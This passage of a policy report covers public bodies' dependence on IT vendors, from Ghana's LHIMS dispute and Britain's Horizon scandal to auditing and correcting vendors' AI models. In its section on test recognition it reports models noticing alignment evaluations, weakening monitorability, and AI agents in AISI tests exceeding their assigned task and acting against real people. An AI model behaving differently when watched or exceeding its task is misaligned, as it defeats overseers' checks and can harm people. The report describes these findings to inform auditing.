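On these figures, the ministry had paid roughly $10 million ahead of the work. That is a real weakness in how it managed the contract, but a much smaller one than Akandoh's comparison suggests. The ministry and Lightwave also disagree about how many laptops the company owed. The ministry says 13,172 and Lightwave says 9,544, though they agree that 7,060 arrived. A doctor who had worked with LHIMS told MyJoyOnline that she had seen no audit report, and Okoe-Boye complained that the ministry had withheld the report from the company.

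### Who switched it off?

Akandoh told parliament that Lightwave turned the system off whenever it wanted something. Okoe-Boye says there is no evidence of this, but Tech Labari's *Lightwave Revoked, Then Reactivated Its Digital Electronic Medical Record Services* reports that the company cut hospitals off by suspending all LHIMS services on 31 May 2025. Lightwave blamed delays in extending its contract, and restored the services after talks with the ministry.

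The longer breakdown that autumn is harder to explain. Akandoh said the system had been failing for more than two months and had been completely down for about two weeks. Lightwave replied that LHIMS was still running normally at 211 facilities, and that the company had lost contact only with facilities that had disconnected or shut out its support staff. GhanaWeb's *When Progress Meets Backward Steps*, an opinion column, describes church-run hospitals using LHIMS without interruption. If these accounts are right, Lightwave had not shut down the whole network, but it may still have withdrawn help from some hospitals.

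By then the two sides had no contract in force. The ministry offered a maintenance agreement if Lightwave would hand over the data and give officials administrator access, which would let them control the system and see everything in it. Akandoh says the company insisted on deleting those clauses. Lightwave denies this and says it sent back a revised draft but got no reply. It also says the ministry had not paid it for eight months' work in 2025 and had earlier taken an average of ten months to pay bills due in 36 days. Okoe-Boye says the expired contract required unresolved disputes to go to an independent adjudicator, but that the ministry skipped this step.

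The breakdown harmed patients, regardless of who caused it. MyJoyOnline reported that staff lost access to records going back to 2020 and wrote notes in exercise books. Elliot Koranteng, a kidney specialist at Komfo Anokye Teaching Hospital, gave the example of a patient with a blood creatinine level of 200. Without earlier results, he could not tell whether the level had fallen from 300, a sign that the kidneys were improving, or risen from 100, a sign that they were getting worse. He also had to rely on some patients to remember their own medicines.

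### Where were the company and the data?

Akandoh said the server was "far away in India". Fact-Check Ghana, a project of a West African media foundation, examined the company's ownership in *Who owns Lightwave E-Health Solutions?* (Asante, 2025). The company register shows that Lightwave was incorporated in Ghana in November 2015 and that its beneficial owner is Sampson Djaba, who was reportedly born in Ghana. Djaba also owns a sister company in Atlanta, which signed the first, smaller contract in 2016. IMANI had reported earlier that Plus91, a small firm in Pune, India, did much of the installation work and that LHIMS was a rebranded version of its product. That would connect the system to India without putting any patient's records there.

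The register could not show where the servers were. Lightwave says the records are in a server room at the ministry's headquarters in Accra. The ministry's spokesman, Tony Goodman, told MyJoyOnline that those machines were only backups and that the main server was "not in Ghana because we don't have access". But lack of access doesn't show that the server was abroad, since a contractor can also control a local one. His better point was that technicians were having to reconstruct the data, which they would hardly do if they had a usable copy. This supports the claim that the ministry lacked control, but it doesn't establish that the data was abroad.

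Despite their dispute, both sides say the data belonged to the state and the software to Lightwave, which licensed it only for the length of the contract. When the contract ended, the ministry still owned the records but had no right to keep using the program that displayed them.

The ministry's power to audit was therefore limited. It could count laptops and connected clinics, but after nine years of working with Lightwave it was still asking for administrator access. It could raise the matter in its steering committee, which included its own IT directorate and the heads of teaching hospitals. The ministry also depended on Lightwave for corrections. IMANI cites a 2019 study of one hospital where 41 per cent of staff could not produce the performance reports they needed, and the ministry could not change the program for them. When the ministry retired LHIMS, it had neither a complete copy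 of the records that doctors could use nor a replacement running in most hospitals.

### The replacement after a year

On 29 October 2025 Akandoh announced that the Ghana Health Information Management System (GHIMS), which he said belonged to the state, would replace LHIMS within four weeks, starting with the largest hospitals. The ministry still needed an outside contractor, and Graphic Online reported that it had engaged Axon. In Citi Newsroom's *NHIS System Saga* (2025), Okoe-Boye called the new supplier a competitor of Lightwave that had wanted the work for eight years. State ownership could still be an improvement if the ministry holds the code and passwords and can give them to another contractor. Owning the data alone would not be an improvement, since Lightwave says the ministry always owned it.

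Reports soon conflicted over how far the rollout had gone. In mid-November the ministry announced that GHIMS was in active use at Cape Coast Teaching Hospital. Agbove (2025), in the fact-check *Cape Coast Teaching Hospital not actively using GHIMS; Health Minister's claim false*, reported that doctors and nurses there said anonymously that no department was using it. The hospital replied that five units were using the system and that the fact-checkers had never contacted its management, according to Acquah (2025), in *CCTH rejects Fact-Check report, says GHIMS fully deployed in key units*. By the hospital's own account, staff in its other departments were still in training three weeks after the announcement.

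A year later the evidence is still thin and partisan. *Afenyo-Markin demands briefing on hospital patient data access issues* (The New Statesman, Ghana, 2026) reports that on 20 November 2026 the opposition leader, Alexander Afenyo-Markin, told parliament that doctors and nurses had written to him about unreliable patient data at various hospitals. Akandoh answered the following week that the new vendor's system had worked for the past year, and blamed Lightwave for the return to paper in some hospitals. *Health Minister addresses vendor failure and data management reforms* (The New Statesman, 2026), which openly supports his decision, does not report how many hospitals use GHIMS or how many of the old records the ministry recovered.

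Meanwhile, the Ghana Health Service lost a different system, DHIMS2, for about a week. DHIMS2 holds the country's routine health statistics and runs on the open-source DHIS2. On 29 October 2026 the American hosting company Akamai reportedly suspended the service's platforms over an unpaid bill of $64,510.95 (Ghanaian Times, *Minority in parliament demands answers over shutdown*, 2026). The ministry said patient records on GHIMS were not affected, and *DHIMS2 restored after payment of outstanding $64,000 hosting fees* (2026) reports that DHIMS2 came back once the bill was paid. A Ghanaian host might also have cut off a customer that did not pay. Using open-source software did not prevent the outage, just as it had not protected PEPFAR's DATIM.

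### The British Post Office's Horizon system

Subpostmasters, who are mostly self-employed, run most branches of Britain's state-owned Post Office under contract. From 1999 they had to keep their accounts on Horizon, a computer system built and run by ICL, a British company owned by Japan's Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office usually made the subpostmaster pay the difference, and it prosecuted many subpostmasters for theft or false accounting. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases involving Horizon, about 700 of them in prosecutions brought by the Post Office itself.

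Some 555 claimants sued the Post Office. In December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser of the High Court found in *Bates v Post Office (No 6: Horizon Issues)* that the original version of Horizon was not remotely robust and that bugs had created false shortfalls. Fujitsu's engineers had listed known bugs in a database called the Known Error Log, which subpostmasters could not see. The Post Office at first resisted disclosing it to the claimants.

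In July 2025, Sir Wyn Williams, who chaired the public inquiry into the Post Office, published the first volume of his report. He concluded that senior and junior Post Office employees knew, or at least should have known, that the original system could make errors, while the organisation maintained that its data was always accurate.

Fujitsu's support staff could also change branch accounts remotely. Fraser found that in the original system they could insert transactions without the subpostmaster's knowledge, and that these could look as if they had come from the branch. The Post Office's auditors, Ernst & Young, warned it in 2011 about Fujitsu staff with excessive access to the system. Deloitte, which advised the Post Office, told it in 2014 that Fujitsu could add transactions. In 2015 the Post Office was still publicly denying that anyone could alter branch records remotely.

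Defendants needed Fujitsu's detailed logs to show any of this. The Post Office had to request them from Fujitsu, and its contract limited how many requests it could make each year without paying extra. English courts also presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise, so a subpostmaster had to find signs of a fault in a system that only the other side could examine. Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Yorkshire, called the helpline 91 times about his shortfalls. The Post Office sued him for about £25,000, and he represented himself and lost in 2007. The court ordered him to pay £321,000 in costs, which bankrupted him.

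In *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021) the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions. It held that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's reliability properly or disclose what it knew, and had in effect left defendants to prove that the shortfalls were not real. In 2013 one of the Post Office's barristers had advised it that a Fujitsu engineer who gave expert evidence for the prosecution had not told the courts about bugs he knew of. The people already convicted did not learn of that advice until 2020.

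### What the reviewers could see

In 2012 the Post Office hired Second Sight, a small firm of forensic accountants, to look into the complaints. In its interim report in July 2013, Second Sight described two faults that had affected 76 branches, but said it had so far found no evidence of system-wide problems. The Post Office publicised the second finding more than the first. When Second Sight asked for the complete legal files on prosecutions, the Post Office refused, and in 2015 it ended the firm's contract shortly before the final report. The Post Office therefore allowed an outside audit but decided what the auditors could read and when they had to stop.

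Correction was also slow and secretive. In 2015 a subpostmaster in Dalmellington, Scotland, transferred £8,000 in cash to a branch, and Horizon recorded the transfer four times because a screen had failed to close. Fujitsu then found 112 similar incidents at 88 branches, going back to 2010. For five years staff had noticed and reversed most of the discrepancies one by one without tracing the bug that caused them. Subpostmasters could not check the repairs because they did not know what Fujitsu had changed.

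Retiring Horizon has proved harder still. The Post Office hired IBM to replace it and dropped the project in 2016. A later attempt to move Horizon from Fujitsu's data centres to Amazon's cloud also failed. The Post Office then set out to build its own system, and the inquiry heard that the expected cost rose from £180 million to £1.1 billion. Nigel Railton, who became chairman in 2024, told the inquiry that the decision to build in-house had set the project up to fail. In May 2025 the Post Office sought new suppliers, including one that could take over Horizon and run it until a replacement was ready.

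The Post Office extended Fujitsu's contract several times, once for £36 million to keep Horizon running until March 2025, and again after that. It could not simply turn the system off, because more than 11,000 branches used it for banking, bills, parcels and benefits. It also had few people who understood Horizon well enough to replace it, because it had left that knowledge with Fujitsu for two decades. By June 2025 the government had paid more than £1 billion to over 7,300 victims of the Horizon scandal. Fujitsu's European head had told MPs in January 2024 that the company had a moral obligation to contribute to the compensation.

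### How much harm came from foreign ownership?

Very little of the harm in Britain depended on Fujitsu being Japanese. The engineers who ran Horizon worked in England for a company registered there, and British courts could summon them and order them to disclose their records. A British-owned supplier with the same contract could have kept the same error log and remote access. The Post Office itself decided to prosecute, to deny that the accounts could be altered, and to restrict its reviewers.

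Fujitsu's nationality may have mattered before the rollout. Papers shown to the inquiry record that British diplomats in Tokyo warned ministers that cancelling the project would harm relations with Japan and Fujitsu's investment in Britain. Ministers also had domestic reasons to go ahead, including jobs at ICL, so no one can say how much the warning influenced them. Still, a purely domestic supplier could not have applied this pressure.

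Nobody has established how far the Ghana case involved foreign dependence. If the main server was in India, a Ghanaian court order might not have reached it. But the contractor, Lightwave, was a Ghanaian company that relied heavily on the ministry for its income and, by its own count, had more than 150 employees in the country. The ministry had more legal and commercial power over Lightwave than it would have over a large American AI company, and it still could not get the passwords. It had ordered hospitals to drop the local products that might have served as a fallback, then let the contract expire with no agreed handover.

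The two public bodies also failed in different ways. By its own account, Ghana's ministry wanted to inspect the system but could not. The Post Office could have learned much more from Fujitsu than it did, but proof that Horizon was unreliable would have undermined its prosecutions. Better access rights would have helped Ghana's ministry directly, but in Britain they would have helped only if subpostmasters, courts or reviewers could have used them without the Post Office's permission.

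### A public body that left in good order

Britain's Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency (DVLA) outsourced its IT to IBM in 2002, with Fujitsu as a subcontractor. In September 2015 it ended the contract and took the work in-house while drivers kept using its services. About 300 of the suppliers' staff moved to the agency, so it gained people who already knew the systems. The agency forecast that it would save £225 million over ten years.

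The DVLA had advantages that Ghana's ministry and the Post Office lacked. It prepared for the end of the contract, and it did not try to replace its software and its supplier at the same time. British employment law generally moves staff to the new employer when their work is transferred, which was practical here because many of the supplier's staff already worked near the DVLA's headquarters in Swansea. The DVLA kept its ageing mainframe software and was still replacing parts of it years later, but by then it could decide for itself which parts to replace first.

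## Can a public body audit a model it cannot open?

The subpostmasters' lawyers eventually obtained Horizon's log of known errors. A language model has no equivalent log, because its behaviour comes from billions of weights and even the vendor's engineers discover most faults by testing. Outside auditors therefore have to run tests as well as read documents, and the vendor largely decides how much of each they can do.

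### Four kinds of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that queries alone are not enough. At the time, outside auditors of the leading models could usually do little more than send questions and read the answers, which engineers call *black-box* access. *White-box* access lets auditors inspect and modify the model's inner workings, including its weights. *Outside-the-box* access covers records of how the vendor built the model, such as training data, documentation and internal test results. A public body without white-box or outside-the-box access can still keep its own logs and pin the model's version, which is a fourth practical possibility alongside the three kinds of access.

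| Access | What an auditor can find out | What she cannot find out |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | How often the model gets a chosen set of questions wrong today | Whether an earlier version did better, or why errors occur |
| Queries, logs and fixed versions | Which real cases went wrong, and whether an update changed the answers | What inside the model caused the errors |
| Weights | Hidden abilities, rare failures and some internal causes | What the vendor trained the model on, or knew about its faults |
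| Training records and staff | Where a fault came from and what the vendor's own tests found | How the model behaves, unless she can also run it |

A public body can audit a model for many everyday purposes by querying it. A health ministry, for example, can send a model 500 questions about malaria treatment and have doctors mark the answers. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats query access as the least that an informative audit needs, because it produces evidence about the system in use. The same questions work on any vendor's model, so the ministry can also use them to compare suppliers.

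No finite set of questions can prove that a model lacks a fault. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An auditor who suspects that a model tailors its answers to a user's politics can look for examples, but finding none proves little. If she could look inside the model and found no trace of the user's politics, she would have much stronger evidence that it doesn't tailor its answers this way. A hospital could use the same approach to check whether a patient's religion affects a model's advice. Methods for looking inside models are still imperfect, and nobody can yet analyse a large model completely.

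An auditor who can only send queries also cannot tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter in front of it. Asking the model is not a reliable way to find out, because its explanation may not match the process that produced the answer. For the same reason, a benefits office that has to give a citizen reasons for a decision should not rely on the model's explanation.

A vendor that knows the test questions can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. A public body should therefore keep its questions private, which is difficult when it has to send them to the vendor's servers to run the test.

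Logs help an auditor because they record real questions, including misspelt and incomplete ones that a test writer would probably not think of. Penda and DSIT both keep such logs. If the model version is also fixed, the auditor can repeat last month's questions and know that any change in the answers did not come from an update.

Access to the weights allows more powerful tests. Auditors can calculate which small changes to an input are most likely to make the model fail, instead of guessing. They can also retrain the model on a few examples to see whether abilities the vendor tried to remove come back. A public body without the weights can get some of the same benefit by developing attacks on an open-weight model and trying them on the closed one. Casper and colleagues report that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were developed this way.

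Training records and interviews with the vendor's staff can show why a fault exists. If a model gives poor advice in Kinyarwanda, they may show that the vendor trained it on very little Kinyarwanda text or never tested it in that language. They can also show whether the vendor knew about the problem before selling the model.

Vendors object that deeper access could leak their weights and trade secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their tools on the vendor's servers without copying the weights, or work in secure rooms on the vendor's premises. They cite as a precedent the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries into nuclear facilities. Several of Casper's group worked at Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models and would benefit from better access, but the inspections they cite do take place.

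### How many cases an auditor has to check

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether an update has raised a model's error rate from 4 to 6 per cent. It wants 80 per cent *power*, meaning that it would detect a real rise of this size four times out of five. It also uses a 5 per cent *significance level*, meaning that if nothing had changed, it would wrongly report a difference one time in 20. The number of cases it needs from each period is:

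7.85 × (0.04 × 0.96 + 0.06 × 0.94) ÷ 0.02² ≈ 1,860

The figure 7.85 comes from the chosen power and significance level. The part in brackets measures how much the error counts vary by chance, and 0.02 is the rise the hospital wants to detect. Experts must check about 1,860 cases from before the update and 1,860 from after it, or 3,720 in total. At five minutes a case, this would take one doctor 310 hours, or nearly eight weeks of full-time work. The hospital would need a sample of this size for each language it tests separately, so three languages would take 11,160 cases and 930 hours.

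With only 100 cases from each period, the hospital would detect the rise about one time in ten. Penda's staff found no unsafe advice in the 100 early cases they read, but the true rate could still have been up to about 3 per cent. Larger rises take far fewer cases to detect, about 550 from each period for a rise from 4 to 8 per cent, compared with about 6,740 for a rise from 4 to 5 per cent.

The hospital could save a lot of work by putting the same questions to both versions. Suppose the update introduces errors in 3 per cent of cases and corrects errors in 1 per cent, which again raises the error rate from 4 to 6 per cent. The hospital would then need only about 780 questions, because it can ignore the cases where both versions are right or both are wrong. This method also prevents a seasonal change, such as a rise in malaria cases, from looking like a change in the model. If the vendor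 has already withdrawn the old version, the hospital can still run the test if it saved the old answers.

Even 780 questions per language is a lot for a small ministry. The Nairobi study included a much larger review, but OpenAI paid for it. A ministry could use another language model to mark the answers, but doctors would first have to check that model's marking in each language.

### When a model recognises a test

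All these calculations assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* listed this as an advantage of black-box audits in 2024, but it is no longer a safe assumption for the most capable models.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body within DSIT, tests advanced models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) describes tests of an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96 per cent of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it would misbehave given the chance. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) had already listed as a limitation that the company's models might recognise tests more often than it believed.

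A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour, so the 96 per cent figure does not mean the results were wrong. Alignment evaluations tend to use contrived situations, such as a chance to steal a password. A question about a child's dose of paracetamol, however, looks the same in a test as in a clinic. The finding therefore matters more for auditors who look for deliberate misconduct than for those who count ordinary mistakes. A ministry can reduce the problem further by using real cases from its logs, with names removed, instead of invented scenarios.

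A model's written reasoning can reveal that it has recognised a test, but a public body that receives only the finished answer would not see that reasoning. Even auditors who can read it may not be able to rely on it for long. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, used 25 expert interviews to assess how AI might become harder to audit, monitor and investigate. Seven months later, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

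### What national auditors could examine

National audit offices have legal powers to examine government spending, which may help them audit a ministry's AI. Twelve of them, including Albania's and Switzerland's, worked together on EUROSAI's *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026), which the Israeli office coordinated. Between May 2024 and December 2025, they asked their governments more than 92 questions about strategy, budgets, security, staff and projects.

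The answers suggest that few governments could audit a model well. All 12 countries depended on outside providers for computing, and all were short of AI experts. Every country had a body responsible for overseeing AI, but about half had published guidelines on it. Fewer than half could identify a clear AI budget. Governments monitored their AI projects inconsistently, and they often measured efficiency but neglected service quality or model performance. Most relied at least partly on outside suppliers for software that works in local languages.

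This audit examined how well governments had prepared for AI, and its shared questions did not cover how any model behaved. Some of the audit offices could not get answers to every question, even about their own governments. The comparison is also rough, because the 12 countries define and measure AI projects differently. Still, the shortage of experts is hard to dismiss because every participant reported it.

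Public registers of government AI are another source of information. DSIT's entry on GOV.UK Chat, for example, lists the exact version of Claude, the cloud host and the safeguards. An outsider could use these details to buy access to the same model and test it, although the answers might differ without the department's full prompt and document search.

Canada's federal government published its first AI register in November 2025, listing 409 systems. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of all the entries, found that 86 per cent of the systems were for internal efficiency and that the register concealed much of the human judgement and training needed to run them. A citizen can learn from such a register that a system exists and ask better questions about it, but cannot find out how often it makes mistakes unless the department publishes that too.

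### An evaluator inside Anthropic

METR, a Californian non-profit that tests advanced AI models, has had far more access than these audit offices. For a March 2026 review, METR (2026) received five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of a risk report, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions. In May, METR (2026) judged that another Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version, so an outside review can change what a vendor publishes.

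METR's access depended on the terms of each review. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither. They agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and examples missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

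By then Anthropic had begun to offer much deeper access. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that METR's staff would have access similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company gave up its veto over what the evaluators published. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that Anthropic kept the right to demand some redactions.

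METR used this access to assess how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff over 11 weeks. METR held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and staff numbers. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

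METR could publish its conclusion, but not most of the evidence it found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted that evidence on the grounds that it could help rival developers. METR could tell readers that the redactions existed and that its findings depended on the redacted evidence, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers still have to trust METR's interpretation, and METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in more than one way.

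The private material did correct the public account. Brinsa explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that Anthropic's public August report put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. In the private version, the company's central estimate was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from figures in that version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

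Redactions on this scale can be avoided. METR (2025) found Anthropic's redactions to an earlier report justified on balance. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where it noted otherwise. The pace of a company's research is especially sensitive, because competitors would like to know how the company achieves it.

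Most of what a ministry needs to know is less sensitive, for example how often a model misreads drug names in Swahili or whether a new version was tested in that language. Anthropic could disclose this without revealing much to rivals. But METR got its access because Anthropic wanted an outside body to vouch for its safety claims, and a health ministry with a few thousand licences may have nothing comparable to offer. The ministry would also struggle to staff an audit. *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, 2026) reports that fast development and the cost of computing already strain specialist evaluators.

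### Which governments get to test the models

The British government is one of the few with regular access to unreleased models. AISI had tested more than 30 advanced models since November 2023, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, and had shared the results mainly within government and with AI companies. DSIT runs GOV.UK Chat and houses the institute, so in principle it can draw on expert knowledge of Claude that no other customer of its size is likely to have. But AISI focuses on threats to national security, the economy and public safety, so a model could pass all its tests and still give wrong advice about a pension.

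AISI relies on voluntary agreements with developers. Its American counterpart has also relied on them, and signed its first with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. METR provides technical help to the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. In 2026, companies including Anthropic signed a White House accord promising to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but this promise to the US government does not give other countries the right to send their own auditors.

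Other countries may benefit from these tests indirectly. AISI agreed in May 2026 to share research findings with Australia's AI safety institute, and Britain and Germany announced in June that they would work together on AI risks. Kenya was a founding member of an international network of AI safety institutes in 2024. Governments can learn how to test models through such partnerships, but the partnerships do not require companies to open their models for inspection.

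Testing for the most dangerous abilities also requires secure facilities. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after AI agents it had given internet access went beyond their assigned task and acted against real people. It resumed most of its testing only after it had tightened internet controls and begun monitoring tests as they ran (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). A ministry that checks written medical advice doesn't need such precautions, and should probably leave the dangerous tests to others.

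### Rights under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 replaces some of this goodwill with legal rights, but it gives regulators much more access than it gives the public bodies that use AI. Some of its duties apply to *general-purpose models*, such as Claude and GPT-4o, and others apply to *high-risk systems*. High-risk systems include many medical devices that contain AI, as well as systems that help decide who receives public benefits, rank emergency patients or help judges interpret the law.

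| Who | What the Act entitles them to see | From |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission, through its AI Office | Documents on a general-purpose model and, where these are not enough, access to test it, which may include source code | August 2026 |
| National regulators | Documents and training, validation and test data for high-risk systems; source code if other checks are not enough | December 2027 or August 2028 |
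| A body that builds its own system on a general-purpose model | A description of the model's abilities and limits | August 2025 |
| A body that uses a high-risk system | Instructions covering accuracy and known risks, and the means to collect and read logs | December 2027 or August 2028 |

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for most public-sector uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that fall under EU safety law. Systems that public authorities already use generally have to comply by August 2030. Providers of general-purpose models released before August 2025, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, have until August 2027 to meet their documentation duties for those models.

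The Act partly addresses the problem of foreign vendors. It applies to companies outside the EU that sell there, and generally requires them to appoint a representative in the EU who keeps the documents available to regulators. If a vendor of a general-purpose model refuses to let the Commission test the model, the Commission can fine the vendor up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In Burnat and Davidson's terms, this raises the expected penalty, which gives vendors a reason to take an audit seriously.

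A European hospital gains much less from the Act, which gives it no right to inspect the weights, read the training data or interview the vendor's staff. If it suspects a fault in a high-risk system, it can tell the vendor and the regulator, and the regulator can investigate. Most chatbots that answer general questions and most farm advice services fall outside the high-risk category, so their users get even less information.

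### Countries without such a law

A government that uses a foreign vendor's model can start its audit with what it already controls. Its national audit office can usually demand contracts, prompts, logs and test results from the ministry using the model, without asking the vendor. If the ministry never kept logs, an auditor can still send the model questions through an ordinary account, but she will not know which version answered people's questions last year.

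A public body can also ask for documents that the vendor has already written for the EU. The EU AI Act requires vendors of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. A vendor has no legal duty to give an African ministry the fuller description that it gives European customers, but sending a copy would take almost no effort, and the ministry could learn something from a refusal. Data protection law may provide another route if the system handles personal data, as in the Kenyan data commissioner's 2025 investigation.

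A trade agreement may limit a country that wants to pass its own access law. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada generally forbids each country to demand source code as a condition of letting a company from another member sell software there. It makes an exception for specific investigations by regulators and courts. Its digital trade chapter does not cover government purchasing, so a ministry in those countries can still make access a condition of its own contract, if the vendor wants the business enough to agree.

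## Can a public body correct a model it does not maintain?

Finding a fault in a vendor's model does not protect anyone until someone repairs the fault. Penda's staff could correct their tool's prompt but not the weights of OpenAI's model, and any public body that uses a closed model is in the same position. A new version of the model can also undo repairs the body has already made.

### A wrong answer in Hausa

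Suppose a hospital in northern Nigeria runs a patient chatbot on a foreign vendor's model. A tuberculosis patient who feels well after two months asks in Hausa whether she can stop taking her medicine, and the chatbot tells her she can. Nigerian guidelines require six months of treatment, and stopping early is a major cause of resistance to rifampicin, one of the main tuberculosis drugs.

*Safety That Does Not Transfer* (Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on matched questions in English and Hausa about tuberculosis, malaria and sickle cell disease. Two Hausa speakers marked the 128 answers against Nigerian guidelines, giving 2 for a correct answer and −1 for a harmful one. Five small models that can run on an ordinary computer averaged 1.57 in English and −0.03 in Hausa. The sixth, a leading Google model, averaged 2.00 in English and 1.75 in Hausa, and gave no harmful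 answers. The study is small, and some requests to the Google model failed.

*HealMed* (2026), a larger test, also found that the leading models do much better. It used 1,000 medical questions in each of nine languages, prepared with help from 23 medical experts. Five closed models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, got 79 to 84 per cent of the fixed-choice questions right in Thai, Swahili and Zulu. That was 1.9 to 5.5 percentage points below their average in English and five other widely used languages. No open-weight or specialised medical model in the test exceeded 60 per cent in Thai, Swahili or Zulu.

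A model can be fluent in a language and still get local facts wrong. *NaijaFacts* (2026) tested six leading models on Nigerian statistics and found them less accurate in Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá than in English. A hospital that buys the best foreign model therefore makes the tuberculosis error less likely but cannot rule it out.

Once a nurse or a check of the logs has revealed the error, staff need to reproduce it. A model can answer the same question differently each time. If it gives the wrong advice one time in ten, five attempts will all look fine 59 per cent of the time:

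0.9⁵ = 0.59

With 50 attempts, the chance of missing the fault falls to about 0.5 per cent. Staff can then look for the layer at fault by checking which passage the software retrieved and by asking the question in English. They can also ask in Hausa but request an answer in English, as *NaijaFacts* did, to see whether the model lacks the fact or only has trouble expressing it in Hausa.

### What the hospital can change itself

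| Local correction | What it could fix | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| New instructions or worked examples | This question and close variants | Similar errors nobody has noticed |
| Correct documents in Hausa | A missing or outdated guideline | A model that misreads the Hausa text |
| A filter on answers | Known dangerous advice; answers in the wrong language | The same advice in other words; a patient with no answer |
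| Fine-tuning | Repeated errors of one kind | Facts missing from the examples |
| Approval by a nurse | Errors she recognises | Errors she misses, and a slower service |

Worked examples in the prompt are easy to add and can help a great deal. *AfrIFact* (2026), which tested how well models check facts in African languages, found that they raised some models' accuracy by up to 43 points. Giving the models the correct evidence did not consistently help. The hospital should therefore test the new answers before assuming that adding the national guideline has solved the problem.

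Letting a model reason before it answers may also help. *Benchmarking and Adapting LLMs for English-Swedish Medical Question Answering* (2026) found that reasoning first cut the average gap between English and Swedish scores from 6.2 points to 1.7 in six open-weight models. Five of the six restated the Swedish question in English as they reasoned. Far more training text is available in Swedish than in Hausa, so the gain in Hausa could be smaller.

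Filters work best on faults that are easy to define, such as the Swahili answers that one of the small models gave to many of the Hausa questions. Harm is harder to define. Gabriel's two markers agreed almost perfectly on an answer's language but often disagreed on whether it was harmful, mainly because only one of them counted unintelligible replies to emergencies as harmful. A hospital has to decide what counts as harmful before it can write a filter for it. It also needs tests in each language, because the faults can differ. *Large Language Model Chatbot Responses to Cancer Survivorship Questions in Hong Kong* found that chatbots' English answers tended to suggest services that did not fit the city, while their Chinese answers recommended unproven therapies.

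*Fine-tuning*, which means training a model further on the customer's own examples, is becoming harder to buy. OpenAI closed its self-service fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026, and from 6 January 2027 existing customers will no longer be able to start new jobs. Results for local languages have also been discouraging so far. In *NaijaFacts*, two small models that developers had adapted for Nigeria did far worse than the leading general models. In the Hausa study, the two small models with medical fine-tuning did no better than the others.

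Of these measures, only approval by a nurse could catch a kind of error nobody has seen before. The nurse needs to know both Hausa and the guidelines, and to have enough time to read each answer properly. If the hospital introduced the chatbot because it was short of nurses, it may not have enough of them to check every answer.

### What only the vendor can repair

If the model often misunderstands Hausa, the hospital can patch the answers to questions it knows cause trouble, but only the vendor can improve the model's Hausa, and that requires a new version. Microsoft tells customers that the weights of a model on general release are fixed. This makes the model predictable, but it also means that a repair to the weights arrives only in a later model, and the hospital can't get the Hausa repair without accepting that model's many other changes.

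Nobody appears to have measured how vendors handle fault reports from small customers. The major vendors' retirement policies set notice periods but no deadline for repairing wrong answers. Nagvekar (2026) notes in *Model Upgrade and Migration Strategy for Microsoft Foundry* that Microsoft expects customers to evaluate new models and move their own applications. In November 2026, users complained on the OpenAI community forum about conflicting retirement notices and about a model that had changed although the customer's settings had not. A few forum posts can't show how often such problems occur or how OpenAI deals with larger customers.

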